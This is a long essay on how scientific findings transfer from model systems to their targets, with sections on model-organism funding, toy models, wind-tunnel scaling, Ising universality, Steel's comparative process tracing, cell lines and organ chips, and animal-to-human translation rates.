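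| Transferability | 2: comparative potential, translational potential | 3: representational scope, usefulness for comparison with other organisms, commitment to evolutionary conservation |
| Both | 2: access to the phenomenon, fit with existing theory | 1: representational target |
| Neither directly | 2: commercial uses, emotional and cultural appeal | 1: a vision of molecular research as the basis for medicine and agriculture |

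Some of these placements are debatable. Ethical considerations, for example, count towards productivity here because they limit which experiments a researcher may perform. Even if a few items were sorted differently, most of the listed reasons would still concern how easily researchers can work with an organism. This doesn't prove that biologists neglect transferability, since a single criterion such as translational potential (the prospect of medical use) can outweigh many others. Dietrich and colleagues found no general rule for weighing the criteria and argue that the trade-offs depend on each project's circumstances.

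Some items on the list, such as standardisation, help productivity but make findings less transferable. Studying organisms in isolation from their environment, which is part of the repertoire, has a similar effect. The list includes evolutionary conservation as a commitment that members of the community share. That shared commitment, like an organism's plausibility, is not evidence that a particular finding transfers.

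### The organism or the money

Ankeny and Leonelli doubt that anyone can separate an organism's contribution from that of the research community that studies it. Stock centres, databases and skilful lobbying helped to make scientific successes possible, and those successes then attracted further support. But when a funder decides whether the next grant should go to research on flies or beetles, it still matters whether we learn more from flies because of their biology or because of the resources that earlier grants paid for.

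The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, published an official list of model organisms around 2000. Many researchers believed that working on a listed species improved their chances of a grant. One of the NIH's institutes examined applications for its standard research grant from 2008 to 2015 (NIGMS, 2018). Proposals to study fruit flies, *Xenopus* frogs or zebrafish succeeded 26.1% of the time, compared with 22.9% for all proposals. For 17 rarely studied organisms, such as the hagfish and the nurse shark, the rate was 20.4%.

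The advantage of the three familiar organisms over the general rate is too large to put down to chance, but it doesn't establish favouritism, because people with better tools may write stronger proposals. The figure for the rare organisms rests on only 31 grants from 152 applications, so their underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 27%. Dietrich, Ankeny and Chen (2014), in *Publication trends in model organism research*, found that a place on the NIH list did not guarantee a rising number of publications. The successful organisms tended to be well standardised and to have organised communities that exchanged materials and information.

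Farris (2020), in *The rise to dominance of genetic model organisms*, counted papers and grants in neuroscience and animal behaviour. American papers on fruit flies rose from 53 in 1997 to 106 in 2017, while papers on all other insects fell from 28 to 16. Published research began to move away from less common species before either the NIH or the National Science Foundation shifted its grants. Papers usually appear some years after the grants that pay for them, so the funders are unlikely to have started the change. Farris traces the shift in research to the 1980s and 1990s, when biologists developed powerful methods for altering genes in flies, worms and mice and began using zebrafish.

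Funding probably reinforced the change later. The share of these National Science Foundation grants that went to research on those four species rose from 17% in 1997 to almost 28% in 2017, because the number of grants for other research fell. Papers on the less common fish and insects did not decline significantly in other countries, which suggests that something about American science, possibly its funding, contributed to the decline in the United States.

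The trend is different in biomedical research as a whole, where Peirson and colleagues' *The diversity of experimental organisms in biomedical research* (2017) found that the variety of organisms had increased substantially since 1975. In their sample of 817,239 publications, the share of model organisms fell from 26–28% in the 1980s to 21–22% in the 2010s. They also found signs that variety is considerably lower in NIH-funded research. NIH funding policy might be the cause, but an agency devoted to human health has reason to prefer a narrower range of species anyway.

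On this evidence, much of the established organisms' lead comes from tools and organised communities, and money has done more to sustain that lead than to create it. Sustaining it is expensive. In 2016 the NIH planned to merge the databases for several model organisms and cut the funding of each by 30%. The Saccharomyces Genome Database, a yeast database with an interest in the outcome, warned on its news page, *New & Noteworthy*, that the cut would cripple core work such as extracting results from the literature.

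The lead may also shrink as tools become easier to move between species. NIGMS notes that cheap genome sequencing and CRISPR, a method of editing genes, have made a wider range of organisms practical to study. Better instruments can also reduce the need for convenient anatomy. From the late 1970s physiologists could seal a fine glass pipette onto the membrane of a small cell and measure its currents, so for most purposes they no longer needed an axon as wide as the squid's. But in 2002 Strange complained that the worm's skin still got in the way of this technique.

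## Transferability, or when a finding can be carried over

The form of Hodgkin and Huxley's equations for the squid's giant axon carried over to many other tissues, and so did the voltage clamp. But a neurologist can't use the speed of an impulse in that axon, about 21 metres per second, to work out how fast a patient's nerves conduct.

### What there is to carry over

A number, such as a conduction speed or a lethal dose, tends to transfer badly because it depends on many details of the system. A law, or stable relation between quantities, can hold in a second system with different constants, as the squid equations do in heart muscle. Two systems can share a mechanism, meaning the parts and interactions that produce a phenomenon, even if it runs faster in one or uses slightly different parts. Concepts transfer more loosely. The idea of linked genes, for example, is useful in species whose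 chromosomes look nothing like a fly's. A method transfers if it gives correct answers in the target, however differently the target behaves. The most modest result is a proof of possibility, which shows only that certain ingredients are enough to produce a phenomenon.

The economist Thomas Schelling obtained a result of this modest kind in 1971. He placed black and white agents at random on a grid with some empty squares. An agent moves to a nearby empty square only if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours share its colour. Every agent would be content in a mixed neighbourhood, but after a few rounds the grid separates into blocks of one colour.

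Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, call Schelling's model a how-possibly explanation. It shows that segregation can arise among people who have no strongly racist attitudes, but it doesn't show that Chicago became segregated in this way. Schelling left out income and education, let every agent move at will, and started from a random mixture that never existed in Chicago. A how-actually explanation would have to identify the factors that produced Chicago's segregation.

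"Understanding (with) Toy Models" argues that a toy model can explain how something actually happens, not just how it could happen, when it is embedded in a well-confirmed theory. A model that contains only the Sun and one planet predicts that the planet's orbit is an ellipse. The prediction is slightly wrong because other planets also pull on it, but astronomers can use Newtonian mechanics to add them to the model and calculate how much difference each one makes. Schelling had no such theory of where people choose to live. A sociologist can still make a model like his more realistic by fitting it to data, as Peter Hedström did in a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm, which had 87,924 agents based on demographic records. But hardly anyone can grasp such a large model as a whole, so it loses one of the main advantages of a toy model.

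Reutlinger and his coauthors do not claim that every toy model without a parent theory can show only what is possible. A model with that limit is still useful. Schelling's model shows that segregation can arise without strong prejudice, so anyone who argues that segregation proves strong prejudice has to address his result. That result needs little support from data about real cities because it is not about any particular city.

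### Known and unknown similarities

To carry over more ambitious results, a researcher needs some reason to think that the model system and the target are alike in the relevant ways. The philosopher Mary Hesse divided analogies into three parts in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), using the example of physicists comparing a gas to a collection of billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the properties that the two are known to share, such as motion and collision. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as the balls' colour. The neutral analogy consists of the properties not yet known to belong to either group. Extrapolation always concerns the neutral analogy, because the researcher already knows whether the other properties are shared.

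However many properties a model shares with its target, Hesse required that the properties be causally connected in the model and that nothing essential to the connection belong to the negative analogy, the known differences between the two systems. A toy car can share a real car's colour, proportions and number of wheels, but none of these has anything to do with how the real car moves, so they give us no reason to expect an engine in the toy.

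Researchers can also choose an animal because of a known difference from humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "negative models", animals studied because they don't get a disease that people get. Naked mole-rats, for example, are resistant to cancer. Their resistance may depend on a mechanism that humans don't have, so the findings may be useful to people only as an idea for a treatment.

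### Common descent

Common ancestry often gives biologists a reason to carry a finding from one species to another, and the cell-death genes of the worm *C. elegans* show how strong that reason can be. A developing hermaphrodite worm produces 1,090 cells besides its reproductive cells, and the same 131 of them die in every normal worm. In 1986 Hilary Ellis and Robert Horvitz reported that a mutation in either *ced-3* or *ced-4* keeps these cells alive. A third gene, *ced-9*, protects cells that should survive, and many of them die if it is inactive.

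Cancer researchers had discovered a human gene, *BCL2*, that is overactive in a common lymphoma and keeps cells from dying. In 1992 David Vaux, Irving Weissman and Stuart Kim put the human gene into worms and found that fewer cells died. Two years later Michael Hengartner and Horvitz showed that the proteins made by *ced-9* and *BCL2* resemble each other, and that the human gene could prevent the extra deaths in worms whose own *ced-9* did not work. In 1993 Masayuki Miura and colleagues made the swap in the other direction. They showed that rat cells die when made to produce large amounts of the worm's *ced-3* protein, which resembles a mammalian enzyme that cuts other proteins.

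A human gene could do a worm gene's work inside a worm, even though the lineages that led to humans and worms separated more than 500 million years ago. Genes with similar sequences can do different jobs, so these swaps were much stronger evidence of a shared function than sequence similarity alone.

But the mechanism carried over only in outline, and the number 131 has no counterpart in humans. The worm relies mainly on one killing enzyme, whereas humans have several. In human cells, the death signal often passes through the mitochondria, the structures that supply the cell with energy. They release a protein that activates the human counterpart of *ced-4*, a step the worm lacks. The first mammalian relative of *ced-3* that biologists identified works mainly in inflammation.

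These experiments compared worm and human genes directly. Where that isn't possible, biologists infer the similarity from ancestry, and *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* divides this inference into two steps. First, biologists find the trait in the model organism and several of its relatives, and conclude that their common ancestor probably had it. Then they establish that the target species descends from the same ancestor, and conclude that it probably inherited the trait. Shared descent limits how far the two species can have diverged, because evolution could change the ancestral trait only piece by piece, and the result had to be an organism that could live.

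The argument works best for the parts of a mechanism. Yeast makes ergosterol where humans make cholesterol, but the chemical pathway is much the same. In 2013 Maciejak and colleagues therefore used yeast to study statins, the drugs that lower cholesterol, and gave one of their strains the human version of the enzyme that statins block. They found that the cells compensated by making many other genes in the pathway more active, and experiments on human cells supported this. Yeast has no blood, so it could not have shown whether statins lower a patient's blood cholesterol.

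### A shared governing law

An engineer who tests a scale model in a wind tunnel relies on physics. If air or water flows past an object and is not noticeably compressed, the pattern of flow depends on the object's shape and on a single quantity, the Reynolds number:

Re = ρUL/μ

Here ρ is the fluid's density, U its speed relative to the object, L the object's length and μ the fluid's viscosity, or resistance to flow. The Reynolds number measures the fluid's tendency to keep moving relative to its internal friction. If an engineer expresses every length as a multiple of L and every speed as a multiple of U, the Reynolds number is the only parameter left in the equations of flow. Two objects of the same shape with the same Reynolds number therefore have the same flow pattern around them, whatever their size.

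For a one-tenth scale model in the same fluid, L is ten times smaller, so U has to be ten times larger. To reproduce the flow around a car travelling at 30 metres per second, the engineer has to blow air at the model at 300 metres per second. The drag is

F = ½CρU²A

where A is the frontal area and C, the drag coefficient, is the same for both because the flow is the same. U² rises by a factor of 100 and A falls by a factor of 100, so the little model should experience exactly the same force as the car.

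In practice it won't, because 300 metres per second is close to the speed of sound, about 340, and air compresses at such speeds, which hardly happens around the real car. One remedy is to fill the tunnel with air at ten times normal pressure. This raises the density tenfold and barely changes the viscosity, so the engineer can run the tunnel at the original 30 metres per second. The force on the model is then a tenth of the force on the car.

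A ship is harder to scale down because both waves and friction slow it. The waves have the same shape at both sizes if U/√(gL) is the same, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A one-tenth model would have to move at about a third of the ship's speed to match the waves and at ten times the ship's speed to match the friction. In the 1870s William Froude dealt with this by matching the waves and calculating the friction separately.

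Extrapolation is rarely more secure than this, because few other researchers know their target as well as these engineers do. They know which equations govern it, and they use the model because they can't work out by hand what those equations imply for a whole car.

### Universality

In some cases physicists can carry a number from one system to another even though the two obey different laws on a small scale. The standard example is the Ising model, the grid of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbours. At low temperatures most of the magnets point the same way. As the temperature T approaches a critical value Tc from below, the average magnetisation M falls to zero, and close to Tc it does so according to

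M ∝ (Tc − T)^β

where β is called a critical exponent. A fluid behaves in a similar way. Below its critical temperature it can exist as a liquid and a vapour with different densities, and close to that temperature the difference in density shrinks according to the same formula. Other exponents describe other quantities. The exponent γ describes how sharply the magnets' response to an outside magnetic field grows near Tc, and ν how quickly the distance over which magnets influence each other grows.

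| | Two dimensions (square grid) | Three dimensions (cubic grid) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical temperature, in units of J/k | 2.269 | 4.512 |
| β | 1/8 | about 0.326 |
| γ | 7/4 | about 1.237 |
| ν | 1 | about 0.630 |

J is the strength of the interaction between neighbouring magnets and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The two-dimensional values are exact and come from a solution that Lars Onsager began in 1944. Nobody has solved the three-dimensional model exactly, so physicists calculate its values numerically.

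Experiments on fluids such as xenon and carbon dioxide give values of β of around 0.33. In manganese fluoride, a crystal whose atomic magnets can point only one way or the other along a single axis, the magnetic order also disappears with an exponent of about 0.33. In the layered crystal K₂CoF₄, where the magnets interact almost entirely within flat sheets, the exponent is about 0.12, close to the two-dimensional value of 1/8. The critical temperatures, however, are about 290 kelvin for xenon, 304 for carbon dioxide and 67 for manganese fluoride, and the Ising model predicts none of them. Even within the model, changing the grid from square to triangular raises the critical temperature from 2.27 to 3.64 in the model's units but leaves β at 1/8.

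Physicists call this agreement universality and explain it with a procedure called renormalisation. Leo Kadanoff proposed the basic idea in 1966, and the physicist Kenneth G. Wilson turned it into a method of calculation a few years later. For example, a physicist can divide the grid into blocks of three by three magnets and replace each block with a single magnet that points the way most of the nine did. The result is a coarser grid, with slightly different rules for how neighbours affect each other. The physicist then does the same to the coarser grid, and so on.

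Most differences between systems, such as the shape of the grid or a weak force between more distant magnets, fade with each repetition. Systems that started with different rules end up with the same ones, provided they have the same number of dimensions and their magnets can point in the same set of directions. But a small departure from the critical temperature grows with each repetition, at a rate that determines ν. This rate is the same for all these systems because they now follow the same rules. The critical temperature is the starting temperature from which the departure never grows, and it depends on all the details that later faded.

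The same argument implies that the Ising model's exponents do not transfer to systems in other universality classes. If atomic magnets can point in any direction in space, the system belongs to a different class, in which β is about 0.37. So a physicist has to find out which class a material belongs to before applying the Ising exponents to it.

Hangleiter describes the Ising model as representing a type of phenomenon that includes magnetism in iron-like materials and the cloudiness of a fluid near its critical point. Philosophers disagree about whether such a model explains what happens in a real fluid. Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued in 2014 that it can, even though it describes hardly anything in the fluid correctly. In one of their example models, particles hop between the points of a grid and collide according to simple rules. On a large scale, the model reproduces the way a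 real fluid flows through a pipe. In their view, this "minimal model" explains the flow because a separate argument, such as renormalisation, shows that the model and real fluids belong to the same class and that the details in which they differ are irrelevant.

Marc Lange replied in 2015 that belonging to the same class as its target can't be what makes the model explanatory, because the relation is symmetric. Xenon belongs to the same class as the Ising model, but nobody thinks that xenon explains the Ising model's behaviour. He also suspected that Batterman and Rice still relied on the ordinary view that a model explains through the features it shares with its target, since the systems in a class share such features. Travis McKenna defended Batterman and Rice in 2021, arguing that they wanted to explain a pattern found in many systems, whereas Lange had treated the model as an explanation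 of one particular system.

Lange's point about direction seems right for explanation, but it doesn't undermine extrapolation, which can run both ways. A physicist who trusted the measurements on xenon could use them to estimate the exponent of the unsolved three-dimensional model. Transferability depends on a demonstration that the details are irrelevant, and most toy models lack one. As Reutlinger and colleagues point out, it is far from clear that income makes no difference to segregation, so the justification used in physics doesn't extend to Schelling's model.

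### Sampling

Statisticians can carry a finding over without knowing any mechanism or law, provided that they drew the cases they studied at random from the population of interest. Suppose that a biologist nets 400 fish at random from a lake and finds a parasite in 80 of them. Her estimate for the whole lake is 20%, and its standard error is

√(0.2 × 0.8/400) = 0.02

so the true figure probably lies between 16% and 24%. She doesn't need to know how fish catch the parasite. But if all 400 came from one warm bay, the calculation would only apply to the bay.

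Hardly any model system is a random sample of the population it is used to study. A researcher who picks 40 mice at random from an inbred strain can draw conclusions about that strain. Adding more mice doesn't extend those conclusions to people, because the population she is sampling contains no people.

Economists have tried to correct for such differences between populations. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives the example of a trial in which smaller classes improve pupils' results, and do so more where the teachers are better. In his notation, the effect of a given reduction in class size is

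b + gW

where W is the quality of the teachers, g is how much quality adds to the effect, and b is the part that doesn't depend on quality. Take b as 1 and g as 2, in points on a test. In a district where W averages 2, smaller classes add 5 points. An economist who wants to predict the effect in a district where W averages 1 can measure the teachers there and arrive at 3.

This assumes that b and g are the same in both districts, and measuring the teachers doesn't show whether they are. Khosrowi imagines that extra lessons make schooling more effective in one place by helping pupils review what they learned in class. In another place, other children look down on pupils who need extra lessons, and those pupils lose confidence and do worse. There g has the opposite sign, so the correction moves the prediction in the wrong direction. To rule this out, the economist would have to find out how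 extra lessons work in the second place, and an experiment that showed this would usually also reveal the effect she wanted to predict.

### The extrapolator's circle

The same difficulty arises for animal experiments. According to *Models and mechanisms*, any account of extrapolation from animals to people has to explain how the inference can be justified when the two differ in ways that affect the result. It also has to explain how researchers can know that an animal is suitable when they have only limited information about people.

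Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks pressed both points in *Brute Science* (1996), arguing that evolutionary theory gives us reason to expect causal differences between species. Natural selection favours animals that can perform a function, such as clearing a poison from the blood, and two species may perform the same function in different ways. Because the parts of an animal interact, a small difference in one organ can also change how the whole body responds. They accepted that animal experiments can suggest hypotheses about people but denied that the experiments can show those hypotheses to be true.

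Only some differences between a model and its target are a problem. Reiss (2017) counts a difference as important if it concerns a feature that is responsible for the causal relation in question. Differences in digestion matter for a claim about poisons, and differences in banking systems matter for a claim that increasing the money supply raises prices. But to use this criterion, a researcher must already know which features are responsible for the relation in the target.

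To know that a model is a good guide to its target, researchers have to know that the same causes are at work in both. But if they already know that about the target, they no longer need the model. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

One way to avoid the circle is to assume that a finding transfers unless there is a specific reason to doubt it, a policy Steel calls simple induction. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where we know least, because a researcher who knows nothing about either system has no specific reasons for doubt.

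Steel's own answer is comparative process tracing, a four-step method meant to show, from partial knowledge of the target, that a model is suitable.

1. Researchers work out the mechanism in the model system, as a chain of stages from cause to effect.
2. They identify the stages at which the target is most likely to differ in a way that would change the outcome.
3. They look for a late stage, a bottleneck, through which any influence of the cause on the outcome has to pass.
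4. They compare the model and the target at that stage. If the cause produces the same change there in both, any differences at earlier stages have not stopped its influence, and researchers can leave those stages unexamined.

His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by moulds that grow on food. People who had eaten more of it had higher rates of liver cancer, but many of them also carried hepatitis B, a virus that can itself cause liver cancer. Researchers could not ethically feed aflatoxin to people to test whether it was the cause. Rats that ate it developed liver cancer, while mice were highly resistant, so researchers needed to know which of the two animals humans resemble.

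The body converts aflatoxin into a reactive form, which it may then make harmless. Mice produce the reactive form at a higher rate than rats or humans, but they are resistant because they have an unusually effective enzyme that disposes of it (Eaton, Bammler and Kelly 2001). Rats and humans dispose of it much less effectively, so comparing only the rates of production would have wrongly suggested that mice were in the greatest danger. In rats, the reactive form binds to DNA and causes a characteristic mutation, which researchers also found in human cells exposed in a dish. Steel concluded that the rat was the better model.

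Trott adds that human cells had even more of the damaged DNA than rat cells did, so the effect in rats may be a lower limit for the effect in people. But the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living rats, which could account for some of the difference.

### Objections to process tracing

According to Khosrowi, Julian Reiss has questioned whether the aflatoxin researchers avoided the circle. His doubt has some merit, because by the time they had found the mutation in human cells, they had done a good part of the work in the target. But the rats still helped them work out which stages to compare. The rats also showed the last step, from the mutation to a tumour in a living animal, which cells in a dish could not have shown.

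Francesco Guala's criticism is milder. In *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, he calls Steel's account the best analysis of extrapolation so far, but he thinks it is similar in spirit to earlier accounts based on analogy and improves on them mainly by being more detailed. In Hesse's terms, Steel tells researchers which part of the neutral analogy to investigate first.

A more serious problem is that a bottleneck in the model may not be one in the target. In 2006 six volunteers in a drug trial received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells by attaching to a receptor on their surface. The dose was one five-hundredth of one that had not harmed monkeys, and the outer part of the receptor is identical in the two species. The volunteers had a violent and dangerous immune reaction. One proposed explanation is that the cells that drove the reaction in humans have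 the receptor, while the equivalent cells in monkeys lack it. If so, people shared the mechanism that researchers had studied in monkeys but also had a second route from the drug to harm, which process tracing along the first route would not have revealed.

*Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* recommends repeating an experiment in several species that differ from one another as well as from humans, much as Levins compared several mathematical models. In 1913 Nikolai Anitschkow showed that feeding cholesterol to rabbits damages their arteries, and later researchers obtained the same result in other species. Species that respond differently are also useful, because researchers who can explain the difference know what to look for in people.

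Process tracing faces another difficulty when nobody has yet tried the treatment in the target. Khosrowi points out that in the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer, and the question was what had caused it. Policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something new. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region and a government wants to know whether they will do so in another. The nets will work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. If nobody in the second region has received a net, statistics from that region can't show how people there would use them. Handing some out would answer the question but make the first region's results unnecessary.

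Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the chain separately. Researchers could catch local mosquitoes and check whether the insecticide kills them, and they could ask residents what they would do with a free net. The residents' answers may be mistaken or dishonest, but they are some evidence about the second region. Without them, the government would be hoping that the two regions are alike.

An intervention can also change the target so much that earlier knowledge of it no longer applies. Steel takes an example from the anthropologist James Scott, who described a Malaysian village where a new irrigation scheme let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone was better off. But the farmers now had to clear the first crop quickly to make room for the second, and landowners found it better to rent harvesting machines than to hire their poorer neighbours. Wages declined,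 as did the customs of feasts and harvest bonuses that landowners had used to secure labour. Even an entirely accurate study of village life before the scheme could have missed these effects.

### One finding at a time

Rats were a good model for studying aflatoxin but a poor one for statins. In the 1970s Akira Endo and his collaborators tested the first statin, compactin, on rats and found that it had almost no effect on their blood cholesterol. His employer, the Japanese company Sankyo, nearly abandoned the drug. Endo kept working on it and found that the rat's liver responds by producing more of the enzyme that the drug blocks, which cancels the effect. Compactin then worked in dogs and monkeys, and statins are now a common treatment for people. Yet dogs had been among the exceptions in the earlier research on feeding cholesterol to animals, so they were a poor model for one question about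 cholesterol and a good one for another.

Cases like these support Sartori's claim that researchers have to justify each finding separately. Besides local keys, he describes broad keys, which are general assumptions about how a model relates to its target, such as that mammals handle cholesterol in much the same way. Even a local key can depend on how researchers ran the test. If they test the one-tenth model in ordinary air, the force on it equals the force on the car, but in compressed air it is a tenth of that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers ideally use a broad key to choose which local keys to try, and revise the broad key when the local ones fail.

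Taken strictly, Sartori's claim would make an organism's general record irrelevant to whether the next finding in it is true of people, which seems too strong. If 60 of the last 100 findings about how rats metabolise poisons also held in humans, that is some reason to expect the next such finding to hold, much as a sample of 400 fish is evidence about the rest of the lake. But the record covers only findings of the same kind, chosen in the same way, so it is not a sound basis for predicting how people will respond to a statin.

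## Cell cultures and laboratory animals as stand-ins for people

Medical researchers use cells and animals as stand-ins for patients and later try many of the same treatments on people. Unlike most scientists, they can therefore count how often a finding transfers to people. The rate depends heavily on what they compare, and one review produced figures of both 5% and 86%.

### What a cell culture keeps and loses

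In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore cut a sample from Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour without asking her. The cells doubled about once a day in George Gey's laboratory and became HeLa, the first human cell line. A cell line is a population of cells that keeps dividing indefinitely in the laboratory. Biologists can freeze HeLa cells, post them and grow them by the billion.

A cell in a dish still copies its DNA, builds proteins and can be infected by human viruses. In 1953 Gey and two colleagues showed that poliovirus kills HeLa cells, which gave laboratories a way to test the new polio vaccine. Laboratories mixed a vaccinated child's blood serum with the virus and added the mixture to the cells, which survived if the serum contained enough antibodies. Such tests had previously required monkeys. The result transfers well to people because the test measures only whether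 antibodies can stop the virus from infecting a human cell.

Cells in culture lack the surroundings they had in the body. In the liver, cells sit in a fixed arrangement, blood brings them nutrients and hormones, and immune cells move among them. On flat plastic, liver cells from a donor lose most of their drug-processing enzymes within days, so researchers can't use them to detect a drug that becomes poisonous only after the liver alters it. A culture without immune cells can't reproduce an immune attack, and no dish of cells can show how much of a swallowed pill reaches the brain.

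Adding immune cells may not be enough either. TGN1412, the antibody that harmed volunteers after monkeys had tolerated it, also looked safe in a standard test on human cells. Richard Stebbings and colleagues reported in 2007 that human white blood cells hardly reacted to the dissolved antibody but reacted strongly to antibody fixed to a surface. Although the standard test used cells from the right species, it left out some condition that the body supplies.

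HeLa cells are also abnormal. They contain DNA from a papillomavirus that disables two of the cell's controls on division, and they typically have between 70 and 90 chromosomes instead of 46. When Jonathan Landry and colleagues sequenced a HeLa line in 2013, they found unusual activity in the genes for cell division and DNA repair. HeLa cells are therefore poorly suited to studying how a healthy cell stops dividing. The line has also changed over the decades. Yansheng Liu and colleagues compared 14 HeLa samples from 13 laboratories in 2019 and found substantial differences in their genes and proteins, so two laboratories may get different results from what they believe are the same cells.

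Cell lines are sometimes mislabeled. In 1966 the geneticist Stanley Gartler reported that 18 human cell lines, supposedly from different people and tissues, all had the same rare combination of enzyme variants as HeLa. HeLa cells had evidently got into the other cultures and outgrown them. An international register now lists more than 500 misidentified lines. Serge Horbach and Willem Halffman estimated in 2017 that 32,755 articles reported research on such cells.

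Extrapolating from a cell line to a disease can fail simply because the line has been misidentified. In 2010 Jasper Boonstra and colleagues showed that three cell lines used to study a cancer of the oesophagus actually came from tumours of the lung, bowel and stomach. More than 100 publications had relied on these lines, and doctors were recruiting patients for trials based partly on the results. The mistake would invalidate a finding about what makes oesophageal cancer distinctive, though not one about how all cells copy DNA. A cheap genetic test can establish which person a line came from.

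### Organoids and organ chips

Biologists have tried to restore some of what a flat culture loses by growing organoids, small clumps of cells that arrange themselves into something like a natural tissue. In 2009 Toshiro Sato, Hans Clevers and colleagues grew single stem cells from a mouse's intestine into structures with the pits and main cell types of the intestinal lining.

An organ chip adds flowing liquid and mechanical forces to a cell culture. In 2010, Dongeun Huh, Donald Ingber and colleagues described a lung chip with lung cells on one side of a thin porous membrane, exposed to air, and blood-vessel cells on the other, exposed to flowing liquid. A pump stretches the membrane rhythmically to imitate breathing. When the team added tiny particles, the stretching made the cells absorb more of them, an effect that an ordinary culture could not have shown.

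The best-known evidence that such devices predict human reactions comes from a study of a liver chip. *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*, published in April 2025 by the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines for sale, cites the study. The chip correctly identified 87% of the drugs that had injured patients' livers. This is impressive because these drugs had reached patients. But staff at Emulate, which sells the chip, led the study, and it covered only 27 drugs, including harmless ones.

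These systems are harder to use than HeLa cells. Organoids can take weeks or months to grow and vary in size and shape. They usually have no blood vessels, so the cells at the centre of a large one die. Chips need pumps and trained staff, and the silicone rubber in many of them soaks up some drugs, so the cells receive a smaller dose than the researcher intended. The FDA's *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) says that the agency's scientists worked with Emulate to identify difficulties in measuring the standard chemical signs of liver damage in a liver chip. It also says that validated alternatives to animal tests exist for skin allergies but not for harm to a developing fetus or harm from long-term use.

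### From animals to patients

A laboratory animal has the blood supply, hormones and immune system that most chips lack, but it belongs to another species. To measure how much that difference matters, Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, searched three databases up to August 2023 for reviews of whether particular treatments carry over from animals to people. They found 122 reviews, covering 54 diseases and 367 treatments, including surgery and diets as well as drugs.

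For each treatment, the team looked up the first animal study, the first human study and the first randomised trial, in which chance determines who gets the treatment. They also checked whether the FDA had approved it or whether British or Swiss medical guidelines recommended it. Because development is slow, their main figures cover the 281 treatments first tested on animals more than ten years earlier.

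| Disease | Treatments | Any human study | Randomised trial | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Circulatory, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Muscles, bones and joints | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |

Circulatory diseases account for more than half of the sample, and one review alone examined 190 drugs for cardiac arrest. Without the circulatory treatments, the approval rate would be about 10%, so the 5% figure partly reflects which diseases reviewers happened to study.

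Ineichen and colleagues also compared animal and human results for 62 treatments, each tested in at least five animal studies. Of the animal studies, 79% were positive, compared with 62% of the human studies and 50% of the randomised trials. For each treatment, they compared the share of positive human studies with the share of positive animal studies. The pooled ratio was 0.86, which they describe as 86% concordance.

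A pooled ratio of human to animal success rates can indicate perfect concordance even when the animal results were misleading for every drug. Suppose that drug A succeeds in 80% of animal studies and 40% of human ones, while drug B succeeds in 40% of animal studies and 80% of human ones. The ratios are 0.5 and 2. The usual way to pool ratios is to average their logarithms, which gives exactly 1, or perfect concordance, if both drugs count equally.

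### How 5% and 86% can both be right

The approval rate is calculated from all the treatments, including the half never tested on people. The ratio covers only treatments that were tested on people, and it counts a human study as positive if it reported a benefit, even if the study was small and had no control group. Regulators, by contrast, require large trials and acceptable side effects. *Animal to human translation*, a 2019 review, cites an earlier count with a similar pattern. Of 101 promising findings based on animal data, researchers tested 16 in clinical trials and 12 gave a positive result, which is 75% of the findings tested but only 12% of the total.

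Approval also depends on money. Sueur, who favours replacing animal experiments, accepts in *The 5% Problem* (2026) that a treatment can fail because it is unprofitable or hard to manufacture, neither of which means the mouse was a poor model. A drug may also succeed against a different condition from the one studied in animals. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) followed treatments for sudden injuries that researchers had tested on small rodents. Of 83 drugs with enough human data to classify, only three were clear successes, but regulators had approved another 29 for a different condition.

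Ineichen and colleagues suspect that poor design is the main reason for the gap. Many animal studies and early human trials don't assign treatments at random, or let the people who judge the results know who received what. The two kinds of study can then agree because the results of both are too optimistic, and a rigorous trial later reveals the error.

Selective publication affects the two figures differently. Researchers are less likely to publish an experiment in which the treatment had no effect. In 2010, Emily Sena and colleagues examined 525 publications on stroke in animals and found that only 2% reported no significant effect on the size of the brain damage. They estimated that about one experiment in seven had gone unpublished, and that including the missing ones would lower the average benefit from 31% to 24%. If a treatment fails in animals and nobody publishes the result, the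 treatment never enters the list of 281, so the true approval rate for everything tested on animals is probably below 5%. Ineichen and colleagues point to a bias in the opposite direction, since researchers may be more likely to review how well animal results carry over to people in fields where some treatments have already succeeded.

It is hard to tell whether the ratio of 0.86 is too high or too low. Unpublished failures in animals make the animal share too high and the ratio too low, while unpublished failures in people raise the ratio, as does reporting a disappointing trial as a success. For 49 of the treatments, researchers published the first animal experiment only after the first human trial. Those experiments did not predict the human results, and the researchers who ran them may have known what to expect.

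Of the three figures, the 50% of randomised trials that were positive comes closest to measuring how well results in animals transfer to people, because those trials were a fair test in people of treatments that had mostly worked in animals. But it covers only treatments that looked promising enough to justify a trial. The 5% and 86% figures don't measure transferability.

It also doesn't show how much of the loss is due to species differences. Ineichen and colleagues note that researchers often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, although most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals typically received drugs after about 9.5 minutes and people after 19.4. A drug that has to act within ten minutes would fail in people treated that late, even if mice and people were biologically identical.

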